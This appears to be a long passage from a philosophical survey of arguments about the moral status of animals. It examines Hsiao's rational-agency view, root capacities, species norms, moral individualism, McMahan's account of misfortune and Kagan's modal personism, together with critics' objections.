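Hsiao thinks we should establish what morality is before asking who has moral status, because nobody can decide who belongs to a community without knowing what the community is for. In the rejoinder he gives the example of a new association of otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat doctors). Someone who did not know what otolaryngology was could not draw up the list of members. Morality, he says, is a code of conduct that guides free action in pursuit of the good life. Following it requires the ability to understand what is good, deliberate about it and act for its sake, so he concludes that only beings capable of rational agency belong to the moral community.

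Hsiao then argues that animals are not capable of it, since they have produced nothing like human civilisation and nobody thinks they have duties. A lion that eats a zebra does nothing immoral, and a grizzly bear that mauls a hiker is not to blame. Bruers notes that much depends on what "understand" means. When he called his dog, it hesitated in the middle of the room, looked back and forth between him and the food bowl, and then ran to him. In one sense the dog knew what it wanted and chose. But Hsiao means the more demanding ability to think in general concepts about one's own good and the good of others, and Bruers accepts that dogs cannot do this.

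Bruers's main complaint is that Hsiao speaks of one moral community when there may be two, one of moral agents and one of moral patients. Only agents can use a code of conduct, but it may also protect others. Bruers allowed that one could treat the two groups as the same for simplicity. Hsiao replied that he had argued that they are the same, not merely assumed it. He said that nothing counts as moral unless it bears some relation to rational agency, so moral patients must have the capacity for rational agency in some sense.

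That does not follow, because a pig bears a relation to rational agency whenever a rational agent decides how to treat her. The example of the association of otolaryngologists suggests the opposite of what Hsiao wants. Only doctors can join the association, but much of its code of conduct will concern patients, who need not know anything about medicine. If the association expelled a surgeon for operating carelessly on a child, the fact that the child was not a member would be no defence.

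Puryear finds the weakness in Hsiao's first premise about what morality concerns. He sets out Hsiao's argument step by step, then constructs a parallel argument about suffering, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Hsiao's argument | Puryear's parallel |
|---|---|
| Morality concerns purposeful action in pursuit of one's flourishing. | Morality concerns suffering. |
| The moral community consists of all and only the beings capable of what morality concerns. | The moral community consists of all and only the beings capable of what morality concerns. |
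| Only rational agents can act in this way. | All sentient beings can suffer. |
| Only members of the moral community have moral status. | All members of the moral community have moral status. |
| Animals are not rational agents. | Many animals are sentient. |
| So animals have no moral status. | So many animals have moral status. |

Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on the first premise. Hsiao says it is hard to see what else morality could be. Puryear points out that many philosophers have thought it was something else. Some have held that morality is about promoting everyone's happiness, others respect for a moral law, and others compassion. Hsiao also observes that many disputes in moral theory concern how to live well, which presupposes beings who can act for reasons. Puryear replies that this shows only that some members of the moral community are rational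 agents.

The parallel does not prove that morality concerns suffering, and Puryear prefers a more direct argument. He argues that any being that others can wrong has moral status. Someone who makes a being suffer out of malice or callous indifference wrongs it, and people can treat many animals this way, so many animals have moral status. Puryear is tempted to call the premise about malice self-evident, but concedes that it is hard to argue for. Hsiao would reject it, but it is much closer to what people ordinarily believe than the claim that morality concerns only pursuing one's own flourishing. Even someone who accepts Hsiao's starting point can think that living well includes being decent to creatures that cannot reason.

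### From the sleeper to someone disabled from birth

If moral status requires the capacity for rational agency, a baby appears to have no moral status. Hsiao deals with this by distinguishing levels of capacity. A woman who speaks no Portuguese cannot hold a conversation in it, but she can learn to, so in a more basic sense she has the capacity. Hsiao calls the more basic capacities "higher-order" or "root" and the more immediately usable ones "lower-order" or "developed". He imagines a scale for rationality from C0, the root capacity, to C6, the fully developed capacity, and asks at which level moral status begins.

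Moral status cannot begin at C6. A woman who is asleep or heavily drugged cannot deliberate at that moment, but this does not make it permissible to kill her. Moral status cannot begin at C5 either, because a man in a temporary coma lacks even that capacity, and he has the same moral status throughout the weeks he may need to recover. Hsiao thinks he keeps it because he has an even more basic capacity that the injury has not removed.

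Hsiao offers no cases for C4 down to C1. He argues that it would be arbitrary to stop at any of them, since behind each is a more basic capacity that one could appeal to in the same way. Repeating this step leads back to C0, which he says comes from belonging to the species. A woman with a profound intellectual disability from birth may never have had any of the developed capacities, but she has C0 because she has a human nature. Hsiao adds that we could not call her disabled unless something was blocking a capacity she had.

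Hsiao considers the objection that a line can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary, as the line between day and night is. He replies that he is looking for the best explanation of why people keep their moral status through temporary changes, and that the root capacity provides a non-arbitrary place to stop. A real attraction of his view is that it avoids the difficulty about small steps across a threshold, which *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes as widely discussed, because on his view a being either has C0 or does not.

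But the cases of the sleeper and the coma patient do not establish C0. Puryear suggests that their capacities rest on their actual organs and not on their nature. An unconscious person can still be said to have a capacity for awareness because her brain is intact, just as someone in total darkness still has a capacity for sight because her visual system is intact. If we extend this account slightly, to cover damaged brains that can heal, it explains why moral status survives sleep, drugs, concussion and temporary comas. It also gives a reason not to accept C0, because someone with no brain structure that supports reasoning, or could come to support it, has nothing in her body on which a capacity for reasoning could rest.

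The woman disabled from birth has not undergone a temporary change, so an explanation of why people keep their status through temporary changes does not automatically apply to her. Hsiao has to assume that whatever protects the sleeper also protects her, which may be false. The sleeper has plans for tomorrow, while the disabled woman may have none but can still enjoy her breakfast and suffer from toothache. Puryear thinks a major advantage of basing status on sentience is that it covers her without any appeal to root capacities.

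Sleeping people are also something of a problem for Hsiao's opponents. Bruers proposes giving everyone and everything a right not to be harmed unnecessarily against its will. Computers have this right too, but nobody can violate it, because a computer has no will. A man in deep sleep has no will at that moment either, so Bruers says that killing him in his sleep would violate the right he had while he was awake and wanted to live. That seems sensible for an adult, but a newborn has never formed a wish to go on living. Bruers's account therefore protects her more clearly against pain than against a painless death, and the same may be true of a pig.

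### Can a being have a capacity without the organ for it?

Puryear tests the idea of a root capacity with the example of a human born without eyes. Sight belongs to human nature just as much as reason does, so on Hsiao's view this person has a root capacity to see. We can make sense of that for someone whose eyes are closed or who is temporarily blind, because she still has eyes, but Puryear finds it implausible for someone who has none. On Hsiao's view, an infant with anencephaly likewise has a root capacity for reason.

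Hsiao accepted the consequence in a 2017 article on industrial farming. According to Puryear, Bruers and Erdős, in *On a Failed Defense of Factory Farming* (2017), he argued that the root capacity to see explains why humans develop eyes, so it must be present before the eyes are. He compared root capacities to a blueprint that directs the growth of an embryo. Puryear and colleagues answer that genes and other biochemical mechanisms direct this growth, and that biologists understand most of them well. Hsiao's account faces a further difficulty. If the root capacity to see is whatever makes a human grow eyes, we have least reason to think it is present in a person who never grew any because of a genetic mutation.

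Hsiao could reply that her development was still directed at producing eyes and failed. He argues that something can count as a defect only against a standard of how things should have gone. Puryear and colleagues offer a simpler account, on which blindness is a defect in humans because humans commonly develop sight, and sight helps them get what they want or survive and reproduce. Neo-Aristotelians would say this account leaves something out. But, as with the one-armed man, their standard shows only that something is missing, while Hsiao's argument requires her to have the capacity.

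Perrine asks why, if a person can have the capacity for sight without the necessary organs, an animal could not have the capacity for moral reasoning without the necessary organs. Hsiao thinks we learn what a kind of being is capable of by watching what its members do, so he can answer that humans reason and pigs do not. But then the only evidence that a profoundly disabled woman has the capacity for moral reasoning is what other humans do. Hsiao insists in a footnote that his argument isn't circular, because humans have moral status through having the capacity and not through belonging to the species. In her case, it is hard to see how the two differ.

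The biologist László Erdős attacked the idea in *Veganism versus Meat-Eating, and the Myth of "Root Capacity"* (2015). Hsiao quotes him as calling it "biological nonsense" that nobody can verify. Bruers compares having a root capacity with having a soul, and warns that if we base moral status on something nobody can test for, someone else can claim that only white people have it. Hsiao answers that the principle that we should believe only what science can verify refutes itself, because science can't verify it. He is right about that principle, but his critics don't need it. They can object that in someone who will never reason, a root capacity affects nothing she will ever do or feel, and its only role is to give her moral status.

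### Why stop at the species?

Bruers asks why the regress from C6 to C0 ends with the species. A human being also belongs to the great apes, the primates, the mammals and the chordates, a phylum that includes fish and all other vertebrates. If every human has a root capacity to reason because reasoning belongs to the nature of humans, one could equally say that every chordate has a root capacity to breathe underwater. Land vertebrates would then be disabled chordates. Human embryos even have remnants of gill slits, but Bruers points out that neither these nor the supposed root capacity would let us breathe if we fell into water.

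Neo-Aristotelians can fairly reply that "the chordate breathes underwater" is not a natural-historical judgement, because there is a way that humans live and a way that cats live, but no one way that chordates live. This explains why the species might set a standard of health, but not why an undeveloped capacity should matter more at the level of the species than at the level of the phylum.

Bruers also tries to replace the root capacity with something scientists could check, such as whether a being has an ancestor who had the developed capacity. Most profoundly disabled people would qualify because their parents can reason, and pigs would not. Bruers rejects the proposal because it makes a disabled person's rights depend on luck in who her ancestors were. The proposal also lets root capacities pass only from ancestors to descendants. If a single rational being appeared in a line of creatures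 that could not reason, her children would have a root capacity but her parents would not.

Bruers and Erdős both argue that evolution rules out fixed species natures. Hsiao replies that a nature can stay fixed even when living things stop having it. When one species gives rise to another, he says, the descendants take on a new nature, as matter does when glucose turns into ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Cells actually use the energy from glucose to make ATP rather than turning glucose into ATP, but a uranium atom decaying into thorium would illustrate his point. On blurred boundaries between species, Hsiao says that chemists and physicists also deal with vagueness and still recognise distinct kinds.

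His reply shows that evolution and fixed natures are logically compatible. But there is no series of intermediate atoms between uranium and thorium, whereas a series of intermediate animals connects humans and pigs. Bruers imagines all these ancestors in a row, with a modern human at one end, a modern pig at the other and their most recent common ancestor in the middle. Nobody could find the place where human nature begins. If moral status is all or nothing and comes with that nature, then somewhere in the row a mother had none while her child, who was hardly different, had full status. The intermediate animals are dead, so the difficulty has no practical effect today, but it does suggest that a species boundary is an odd basis for an absolute difference in how beings may be treated.

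### Embryos

A reviewer of the original article asked whether opponents of abortion could use the same argument about fetuses and even embryos. Hsiao answered that they could, that many had, and that their writings had inspired many of his own arguments. When Erdős accused him of inventing the root capacity, Hsiao cited that literature, including books such as *Defending Life* and *Embryo*. Puryear and colleagues charged that he introduced root capacities merely to keep disabled humans in the moral community and animals out. His reply partly answers this charge, because other philosophers had already developed the idea for a different purpose.

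Anyone who accepts the argument has to accept both uses. On this view, a human embryo a few days old has moral status because it has the same root capacity as an adult, even though it has no brain and feels nothing, while a sow in pain has no moral status. Hsiao fairly says that critics must answer the arguments and cannot dismiss this conclusion merely because it is counterintuitive. The embryo's moral status would not settle whether abortion is permissible, since the pregnant woman has rights too. But many people who eat meat also think that fertility clinics may discard spare embryos, and they cannot use root capacities to defend eating meat without casting doubt on discarding embryos.

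### If root capacities fail

Hsiao believes that all humans have moral standing, but says that his main argument does not depend on it. In the rejoinder he supposes, for the sake of argument, that Erdős is right and that root capacities are nonsense. He thinks nothing significant would follow, because moral status might then depend on a more developed capacity to reason, which animals also lack.

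If some capacity for rational agency is necessary for moral status, and animals have none, it follows that they have no moral status. Puryear replies that it would be a serious problem for the theory if it implied that infants, small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities had none either. By Hsiao's four steps, if a baby lacks the relevant capacity, her interest in not feeling pain is a non-moral interest, and an adult's interest in nutrition trumps it even when he could eat something else. Hsiao could still object to eating babies because of what it would do to their parents or to the character of the person who ate them. Like the indirect theories about animals, that explanation leaves out the wrong done to the victim.

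Hsiao could set the required level somewhere in the middle, so that a brain already developing towards reason was enough. Most infants would then have moral status, but people whose brains will never support reasoning would not, and they are the people he needed root capacities to cover.

Or he could say that these people have moral status for some other reason, such as their ability to suffer or their place in a human family. But then a being can have moral status without any capacity for rational agency, so pigs' lack of that capacity no longer shows that they have no moral status. Without root capacities, Hsiao can deny moral status to all animals only by also denying it to some humans.

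## The reply that individuals should be judged by their own qualities

Hsiao protects a woman who will never reason by pointing to the kind of being she is, and so does Quo in Johnson's dialogue. The philosopher James Rachels thought that how we treat someone should not depend on what others of the same kind can do. He argued this with an imaginary chimpanzee. (Rachels wrote before Machan's 2004 essay and was not replying to it.)

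The chimpanzee learns to read and speak English, and eventually he can converse about science, literature and morals. He then asks to attend university classes. Rachels allowed that there might be various arguments about whether to admit him, but examined only one, that classes are for humans because humans can read, talk and understand science and chimpanzees cannot. This chimpanzee can do all of these things, so if the university replies that normal chimpanzees can't, it is turning him away because of what other chimpanzees are like. Rachels called this "not only unfair, but irrational".

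Rachels thought the chimpanzee example showed that the idea behind species norms was wrong, but he could see why they appeal to people. They seem to reflect the decent thought that we shouldn't treat a man worse merely because he was unlucky enough to suffer brain damage.

### What moral individualists believe

Rachels called his view moral individualism. It holds that how we may treat an individual depends on its particular characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to. He used it mainly to demand consistency. If it is wrong to do something to a human because she has certain characteristics, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has them. Consistency can also lower someone's standing. Rachels thought many people were mistaken to believe that the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system in early childhood, deserves more respect than the life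 of an intelligent, sensitive chimpanzee.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, a tribute to Rachels, defends a version of individualism that leaves room for family ties. A father has a special reason to look after his daughter that a stranger lacks. But the stranger still has a reason not to hurt her, and McMahan thinks this reason comes from her intrinsic properties, the qualities she has apart from her relations to others. Individualists accept that if we may kill a certain animal to save several people, we may also kill a human who has no relevant qualities that the animal lacks, provided nobody has special ties to either. McMahan says that almost everyone else rejects this consequence.

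Moral individualism rules out giving a being moral standing because of qualities that only other members of its species have, but it does not settle which qualities matter. An individualist could consistently hold that only those who actually reason about morality have any standing, as long as he accepted that babies have none. An individualist who objects to eating pigs therefore needs a further claim, such as that suffering matters whoever suffers.

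### Johnson's answer to Rachels

Johnson thought Rachels "obviously right" about the chimpanzee, and added that it would be wrong to slaughter and eat a pig with the same gifts. But he denied that the disabled human is the gifted animal's mirror image. His reasoning goes:

1. Anyone who uses a faculty has it. The chimpanzee converses about morals, so he has the faculty, whatever is normal for chimpanzees.
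2. Someone can have a faculty without using it, because it is undeveloped, blocked or damaged.
3. So a disabled woman's failure to reason does not prove that she lacks the faculty.
4. So we can give the gifted chimpanzee the same consideration as humans without having to give an ordinary pig the same consideration as the woman.

The argument from species normality survives Rachels's example because its defender can give any animal that turns out to reason the same moral status as humans. An animal can have the faculty of reason by using it as well as by belonging to a species that normally has it.

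But step 3 only leaves open whether the woman has the faculty. An ordinary pig doesn't reason either, and by the same logic that doesn't prove he lacks the faculty. Johnson distinguished them by pointing out that something has gone wrong with her and not with the pig. Alex Melonas, a reader of his post, complained that this begs the question by crediting her with a potential she does not have. The complaint is a little unfair, since Johnson did give a reason. But, as with the one-armed man, the reason shows that she is missing something, not that she has it in a damaged state.

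Rachels's example also has a limit that Johnson did not mention. Classes are useful only to those who can follow them, so it is natural to judge applicants by their own abilities. A defender can accept this, as in the case of the woman who has no use for a vote, and still hold that whom we may kill depends on kind.

### Failing students and original sin

Several critics argue that it is absurd to give individuals credit for their group. In *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, Nobis (2004) says that Cohen's main premise seems to imply that a student who fails every test and assignment can pass easily if her classmates are passing, and that a person can become a convicted criminal merely by setting foot in a prison. Nobis adds that Cohen's own moral principles would condemn nearly all exploitation of animals anyway. Regan also objected to Cohen's appeal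 to kinds. *Tom Regan on Kind Arguments against Animal Rights and for Human Rights* (Nobis 2016) reviews his objections and suggests stronger ones.

The examples of the student and the prison visitor work well against anyone who thinks it is enough to belong to the right group, but less well against Johnson. A class of students is not a kind of creature, and there is nothing wrong with a visitor who has no criminal record, whereas a human adult who cannot reason has an impairment.

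McMahan gives a case closer to Johnson's version. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true, so that all humans have a sinful nature and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them. But for some unknown reason, God has made one woman without this nature, and she lives in a non-Christian society and has never heard of Jesus. If her standing depends on the nature of her kind, she deserves Hell too. McMahan expects most people to think that a just God would ask whether she is actually sinful. He suspects that people like arguments from kind because these arguments usually raise someone's standing, and that people would like them less if they saw the arguments lower it.

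A defender can reply that sin is a corruption of human nature and not part of how humans are supposed to live, which would make this woman the only healthy human. This answers the example, but McMahan has a more general objection. He argues that a feature belongs to the nature of a kind only if nothing can be a member without it. An infant can be human without cerebral hemispheres, so having them is not part of her nature, however typical it is of humans. Neo-Aristotelians reject this test because they think having four legs belongs to the nature of cats even though Tibbles has lost some of hers. Their sense of "nature" is useful for describing living things, but McMahan objects that a being can lack a feature that belongs to its nature in this sense, and he sees no reason to treat the being as though it had the feature.

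### Is it a misfortune to have the mind of a dog?

In *The Species-Norm Account of Moral Status*, Wilson (2005) disagrees with the many people who feel that a human with the mental powers of a dog has suffered a misfortune, while a dog has not, and that this must matter to how we treat them. He traces the view that moral standing depends on what is normal for one's species to the philosophers Cohen, Kathleen Wilkes and F. Ramsey. He concludes that this view depends on "a faulty conception of loss and misfortune" and that its underlying moral principle is irrational at best.

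McMahan had examined that conception in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), where he asked whether justice requires special compensation for people born with very severe cognitive impairments, on the ground that they are badly off. If a low level of well-being were enough to make someone badly off, most animals would be badly off too, which hardly anyone believes. McMahan therefore separates a being's level of well-being from its "fortune", which is how that level compares with some standard. A contented dog has a modest level of well-being but is doing well for a dog.

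Most people seem to judge whether a being is unfortunate by the standard of its species. On what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below what the mental capacities normal for its species make possible. So a human with the mind of a dog is unfortunate, but the dog is not.

McMahan's first counterexample is an infant with anencephaly. No human falls further short of the human norm, so on this account she should be the most unfortunate human. But she cannot be conscious, and McMahan thinks calling her badly off makes no more sense than calling a plant badly off. He accepts that a defender could avoid this counterexample by applying the account only to beings capable of well-being.

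In the second counterexample, the "Superchimp", scientists engineer a chimpanzee to have the mind of a normal ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces him to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and he lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. On the Species Norm Account, he is now no more unfortunate than they are. McMahan thinks he is clearly more unfortunate, just as a child who suffered the same loss would be.

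He then supposes that the enhanced chimpanzees breed and come to outnumber the others. Their abilities become the norm, so the account implies that the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate, even though nothing has happened to them. McMahan finds this absurd. Calling the enhanced chimpanzees a new species doesn't help, because then humans with an equally large inherited impairment should be a new species too, and the account would no longer imply that they are unfortunate by the human norm.

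### McMahan's alternative

McMahan proposes judging each being against a standard set by its own powers. He imagines that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a very dull man each have a stroke that leaves them with the well-being of a contented dog. Both are unfortunate, but Russell is more so. Since the two men belong to the same species and end up in the same state, the difference must lie in what each had before.

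This suggests comparing a being's well-being with the well-being that its highest capacities so far have made possible. But that standard doesn't account for the misfortune of an infant whose brain is injured soon after birth, because she has never had higher capacities than she has now. Most people would say that something terrible has happened to her. McMahan therefore adds the capacities that a being had the native potential to develop. The table shows how the three standards classify four beings that are equally content.

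| Being | Normal for its species | Highest capacity reached | Capacity reached or native potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Not unfortunate | Not unfortunate | Not unfortunate |
| Superchimp after the injury | Not unfortunate | Unfortunate | Unfortunate |
| Infant injured soon after birth | Unfortunate | Not unfortunate | Unfortunate |
| Human severely impaired from conception | Unfortunate | Not unfortunate | Not unfortunate |

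The last row is the hardest to accept. On McMahan's standard, a man who never had the potential for a richer mental life is not unfortunate if his life is going well for someone with his abilities. McMahan knows that this conflicts with common sense. He imagines two infants who will never develop further, one injured after birth and the other impaired from conception. It seems arbitrary to call only one of them unfortunate. He answers that if doctors could repair the first infant's brain or enlarge the second's, but not both, it would seem more important to repair the first.

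McMahan admits that he cannot say where to draw the line between what counts as native potential and what does not. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that a person born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. A drug that supplies a chemical missing from the brain also seems to awaken a potential that was already there. But if a graft of new brain tissue does the same, then both a man impaired from conception and a dog might have the potential to reason.

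### Can both standards be right?

Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that an individual can be deprived compared with its own past or compared with what is normal for its species, and that we need not choose between these standards. The Superchimp is deprived compared with what he used to be, but not compared with normal chimpanzees. A human impaired from conception is deprived only compared with the species norm. If falling short of that norm is only one way of being unfortunate, the Superchimp is no longer a counterexample.

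Grau also finds the story of the shifting norm less absurd than McMahan does. Suppose that genetic engineering made humans far more intelligent, and that a child was then born with what we now consider normal intelligence. The people around her could reasonably think she had suffered a tragic deprivation.

McMahan's article contains a similar case. A man wakes up to find that everyone else has become much cleverer overnight. McMahan agrees that the man is now unfortunate, partly because being left behind puts him at a disadvantage and partly because he identifies with the others. If the man lived in an isolated colony on a distant planet, and only the people on Earth had become cleverer, he would probably not think himself unfortunate. McMahan says that ordinary chimpanzees and humans with the most severe impairments do not identify with a group in this way, so comparisons of this kind do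 not apply to them.

Identification explains why people feel unlucky, but it seems less able to explain whether they are unlucky. Grau points out that in a later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan accepts several comparison groups, including nation, social class and peers. McMahan therefore needs a better reason to exclude species. Grau has the stronger argument about misfortune, because his view lets us keep the ordinary belief about the man impaired from conception without denying what the Superchimp has lost.

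### What a creature needs depends on how its kind lives

Species norms also seem to affect what is good for an individual. In *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, Anderson (2005) supposes that chimpanzees and parrots can learn as much language as a toddler, and compares them with a human whose potential for language stops at the same point. She thinks it is evident that the human has a right to learn a language. If rights came directly from individual capacities, the parrot would have the same right, which she considers absurd. Their rights differ because their interests differ. Chimpanzees and parrots may enjoy talking to people but get along well without it, while humans need other humans and relate to them through language.

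This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that equal capacities always bring equal rights. But an individualist can explain the case without treating species as morally important in itself. The girl needs words because she can learn some and will spend her life among people who use them. A chimpanzee who had grown up in a human household and depended on people for everything might need words too. What is normal for humans matters here because it shapes the life this girl will lead.

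Anderson applies the same idea to animals. Bears in zoos get profoundly bored when they cannot forage, and she thinks that depriving an animal of healthy behaviour typical of its species is bad for it even if it doesn't suffer. A meat-eater who says that flourishing depends on species must therefore ask whether a pig on a farm can live the way pigs do.

### Why species?

Each of us belongs to many groups, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan asks why species should be the one that counts. A woman may be a human, a primate, a Norwegian and a violinist. If the norms of her species can give her a moral standing that her own qualities do not, it is fair to ask why the norms of her other groups cannot.

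Neo-Aristotelians can give the same answer as they could to Bruers's example of the chordates: neither primates nor Norwegians have a life form of their own. But that makes species special only in judgements of health, not in judgements of standing. (Kagan's own suggestion, that it matters whether a being could have been a person, looks past the species to the individual's possibilities.)

Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, describe a case that shows how odd the connection can look. They imagine a baby called Anomaly, whose parents are human but whose DNA has mutated so much that she is the first of a new species. She could have children with another member of her species, but not with a human. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. Since that is normal for her species,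 nothing is wrong with her.

Timmerman and Fischer use the case of Anomaly to object to a theory on which babies and disabled people have higher status because others can raise them in a relationship aimed at making them persons. The case is at least as awkward for the argument from species normality, which implies that Anomaly lacks the full moral status a human child with the same mind would have. If the defender says that Anomaly counts as human because she looks human, moral status depends on appearance. If he says that she counts because her parents are human, then a puppy born to a woman by a fluke would be human too. He might say instead that Anomaly is an impaired human because one unusual baby does not make a new way of living. But then her claim not to be killed could weaken as more babies like her were born, which is hard to believe.

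Lost potential is no better as a basis for moral standing. Timmerman and Fischer imagine a scientist who edits a newborn puppy's genes so that he could develop into a person. Over lunch she changes her mind and immediately reverses the edit. The puppy, named Briefly, grows into a normal dog. It is hard to believe that he has a higher moral status than other dogs because he had the potential to become a person that morning.

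### Loss of welfare or higher standing

Grau says that judgements about deprivation and judgements about moral status are logically distinct, and that one could be true without the other. He defends only the first kind, and he does not think that caring about humans as humans justifies most of the harm people do to animals. So a critic of the meat industry can agree with him that a woman who has never been able to reason is unfortunate in a way that a healthy pig is not.

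Her misfortune gives other people reason to help her by teaching her what she can learn or developing a treatment. But Bauer and Svolba saw no reason why bad luck should confer moral status, and we do not think it does in animals. A piglet born lame is unfortunate by the norm for pigs, and a kind farmer might take extra care of him, but nobody thinks it is worse to kill him for food than his healthy brother.

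The defender can again reply that the woman's standing comes from being a rational creature, not from her bad luck, and that her disability shows that she is one. Kieran Setiya holds in *Humanism* (2019) that being human is itself ethically relevant, so he does not have to find the faculty of reason in her. An individualist can accept everything the defender says about her health and bad luck, but thinks it shows only how much better her life might have been.

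## Beings that could have been persons, and what people's judgements follow

Shelly Kagan, who asked why species should be the group that counts, based his own view on what the individual could have been. A profoundly disabled woman would have become a person, meaning a rational and self-conscious being, if her early development had gone differently, but a pig would not have become one however well its development had gone. Kagan uses the term "modal person" for a being that could have been a person, because philosophers use "modal" for what is possible or necessary. He suggests that modal persons have a higher moral status than other beings with the same mental powers, and he calls this view modal personism.

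Kagan presented the view in a 2015 lecture, published the next year, attacking Singer's claim that almost everyone is a speciesist. He argued that most people are modal personists instead. He was less sure that they are right, and DeGrazia (2016) notes in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* that Kagan thinks most of the harm people do to animals is unjustified. So modal personism is both a description of what people believe and a moral theory, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

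### Three humans who are not persons

A healthy newborn is not a person yet, but she has the potential to become one. A man who suffered a severe brain injury in infancy had that potential and lost it. A theory that bases moral status on potential protects the newborn but not the man. Kagan's theory protects him because he could have been a person by now.

The hardest case is a woman whose genes meant that, even at conception, she had no potential to become a person. Whether she could have been one depends on whether she could have existed with different genes. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, and some philosophers think the same would be true if the embryo's genes had been different. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, reports that Kagan doubted that small genetic changes would result in a different child. But Kagan also said that if such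 a woman could not have been a person, he would be inclined to deny that she has a higher status than an animal with comparable powers. According to Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Kagan leans in his 2019 book towards the view that people could have been born with different genes, which would make her a modal person.

| Being | Human? | Has the potential to be a person? | Could have been a person? |
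|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy newborn | Yes | Yes | Still can be |
| Man injured in infancy | Yes | No longer | Yes |
| Woman whose genes ruled it out | Yes | Never did | Only if she could have had different genes |
| Ordinary pig | No | No | No, or only very remotely |

The theory improves on species norms in one respect. Lloyd imagines a gene-editing campaign that splits humanity into two species, alike except that they cannot interbreed. By an extraordinary coincidence, mutations give every child in the next generation of one species a severe, heritable cognitive impairment, but only a few children in the other. If status depends on what is normal for the species, the children in the first species count for less than the equally impaired children in the second. Kagan can treat them all alike, since each would have been a person but for an unlikely mutation.

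### Which beings could have been persons?

McMahan thinks far fewer humans could have been persons than Kagan supposes. He believes each of us is essentially a mind, not a human organism, so none of us existed before our brain was capable of consciousness. An infant with anencephaly never has that capacity, so on this view there was never anyone there who could have been a person. Most people with very severe impairments from birth lost the physical basis for personhood before they could be conscious, so they could not have been persons either. Kagan can reject this account of what we are, which McMahan admits is controversial. But it would be strange to have to settle a dispute about personal identity before knowing how much a disabled man's suffering matters.

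McMahan also sees a problem with how Kagan's official definition treats babies. It covers only beings that could have been persons but no longer can. On the usual view of what we are, this includes an infant with anencephaly but leaves out a healthy newborn, though nobody believes that the newborn has the lower status. Kagan allows that one could widen the category to include potential persons, and suggests that a being might count for more the closer it is, or was, to being a person. McMahan replies that a foetus late in pregnancy is closer to being a person than an adult who lost the chance long ago. If the two have similar mental powers, a late abortion might then be worse than killing the adult because his carers found him a burden, which most people would find very hard to accept.

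Another difficulty is that ordinary dogs might qualify as modal persons. Suppose scientists could insert genes that made new tissue grow in a dog's brain, so that she became a person over several years. McMahan and DeGrazia both argue that ordinary dogs would then qualify, at least if modal persons include beings that can still become persons. DeGrazia considers the reply that the enhanced animal would be a new individual who had replaced the dog. But the dog's life and consciousness would continue, as a newborn's do when she learns to reason, and nobody thinks that someone else replaces the newborn.

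Kagan has a better reply, that possibility comes in degrees. The injured man would have been a person if he had avoided one accident, whereas a dog would be a person only if medicine were very different, so she is a very weak modal person. This reply works for dogs today, but if the treatment became as routine as vaccination, a puppy whose owner forgot the appointment would have come very close to being a person. It is hard to believe that her pain would matter more because the treatment had become easy to get. Making possibility all or nothing would be worse because, as Lloyd points out, at some point in the treatment's spread, treating one more puppy would raise the status of all the untreated ones.

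### Why a missed chance should matter

Kagan does not claim to fully explain why it matters that someone could have been a person, but he observes that we may reasonably regret a loss more if the good was within reach. DeGrazia agrees, and says he is sorrier when his football team loses because the last kick hits the post than when the kicker misses by a wide margin. But the team gets no points for nearly scoring. The analogy doesn't prove that moral status works the same way, but it shows that a reason for regret need not be a reason for anything else.

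DeGrazia also applies the idea to sentience. If a being that could have been a person has some of a person's status, a being that could have been sentient should have some of a sentient being's status. He imagines a mouse that is born alive with a working brainstem, but whose cerebrum stopped working in the womb before the mouse could feel anything. He finds it odd to say that this mouse has moral status, and it is not clear what anyone would owe it.

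Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that the view can be supported by more than an appeal to "brute intuition". Smolkin (2019), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, is more sympathetic and answers several objections to what seems to be the best version of the view, but raises others that look harder to answer.

Lloyd thinks the most promising rationale is that bad luck should not be able to deprive anyone of moral status. He tests it with two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but she has no stronger claim to help. So even if bad luck matters morally, it does not seem to matter more when someone nearly escaped it. Lloyd adds that if luck should not lower anyone's status, we need to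 know why luck can raise it. Kagan thinks that a dog born with the mind of a typical human through a genetic fluke would have the same status as a typical human. This is surely right, but the appeal to luck does not explain it.

Lloyd also suggests that near misses seem so bad because we mind them. An office worker who is out buying coffee when Bill Gates drops in to hand out $100 bills will be annoyed for days. If she were too stoical to mind, she would be no worse off than if he had never come. A woman who has never been able to reason is unlikely to brood on the person she might have been, so this explanation gives no reason to think that her missed chance makes her life worse.

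### Singer's response

Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, accepts that Kagan's proposal is not a form of speciesism, but denies that it is new. He takes it to be the view that your interests count for more if you belong to a species whose typical adults are persons, which defenders of natural law ethics have long held and critics have long disputed. Singer's description fits species personism better than modal personism. Kagan starts from the fact that typical humans are persons, but his final view depends on what an individual could have been. The distinction matters because enhanced dogs are a problem for modal personism, while Lloyd's two human species are a problem for species personism.

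Kagan had also attacked Singer's principle of equal consideration. He imagined two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other guilty of a horrible crime, and suggested that the innocent one's suffering matters more. If so, equal interests do not always deserve equal weight, and a difference in species might be another reason to weigh them unequally. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet reports Singer's reply that deterring crime can justify punishment without discounting anyone's suffering. Jaquet objects that Kagan was asking how much the guilty man's suffering matters, not whether to punish him. Jaquet is right about that, but the example does little to justify eating meat, because a pig, unlike the guilty prisoner, has done nothing to deserve its suffering.

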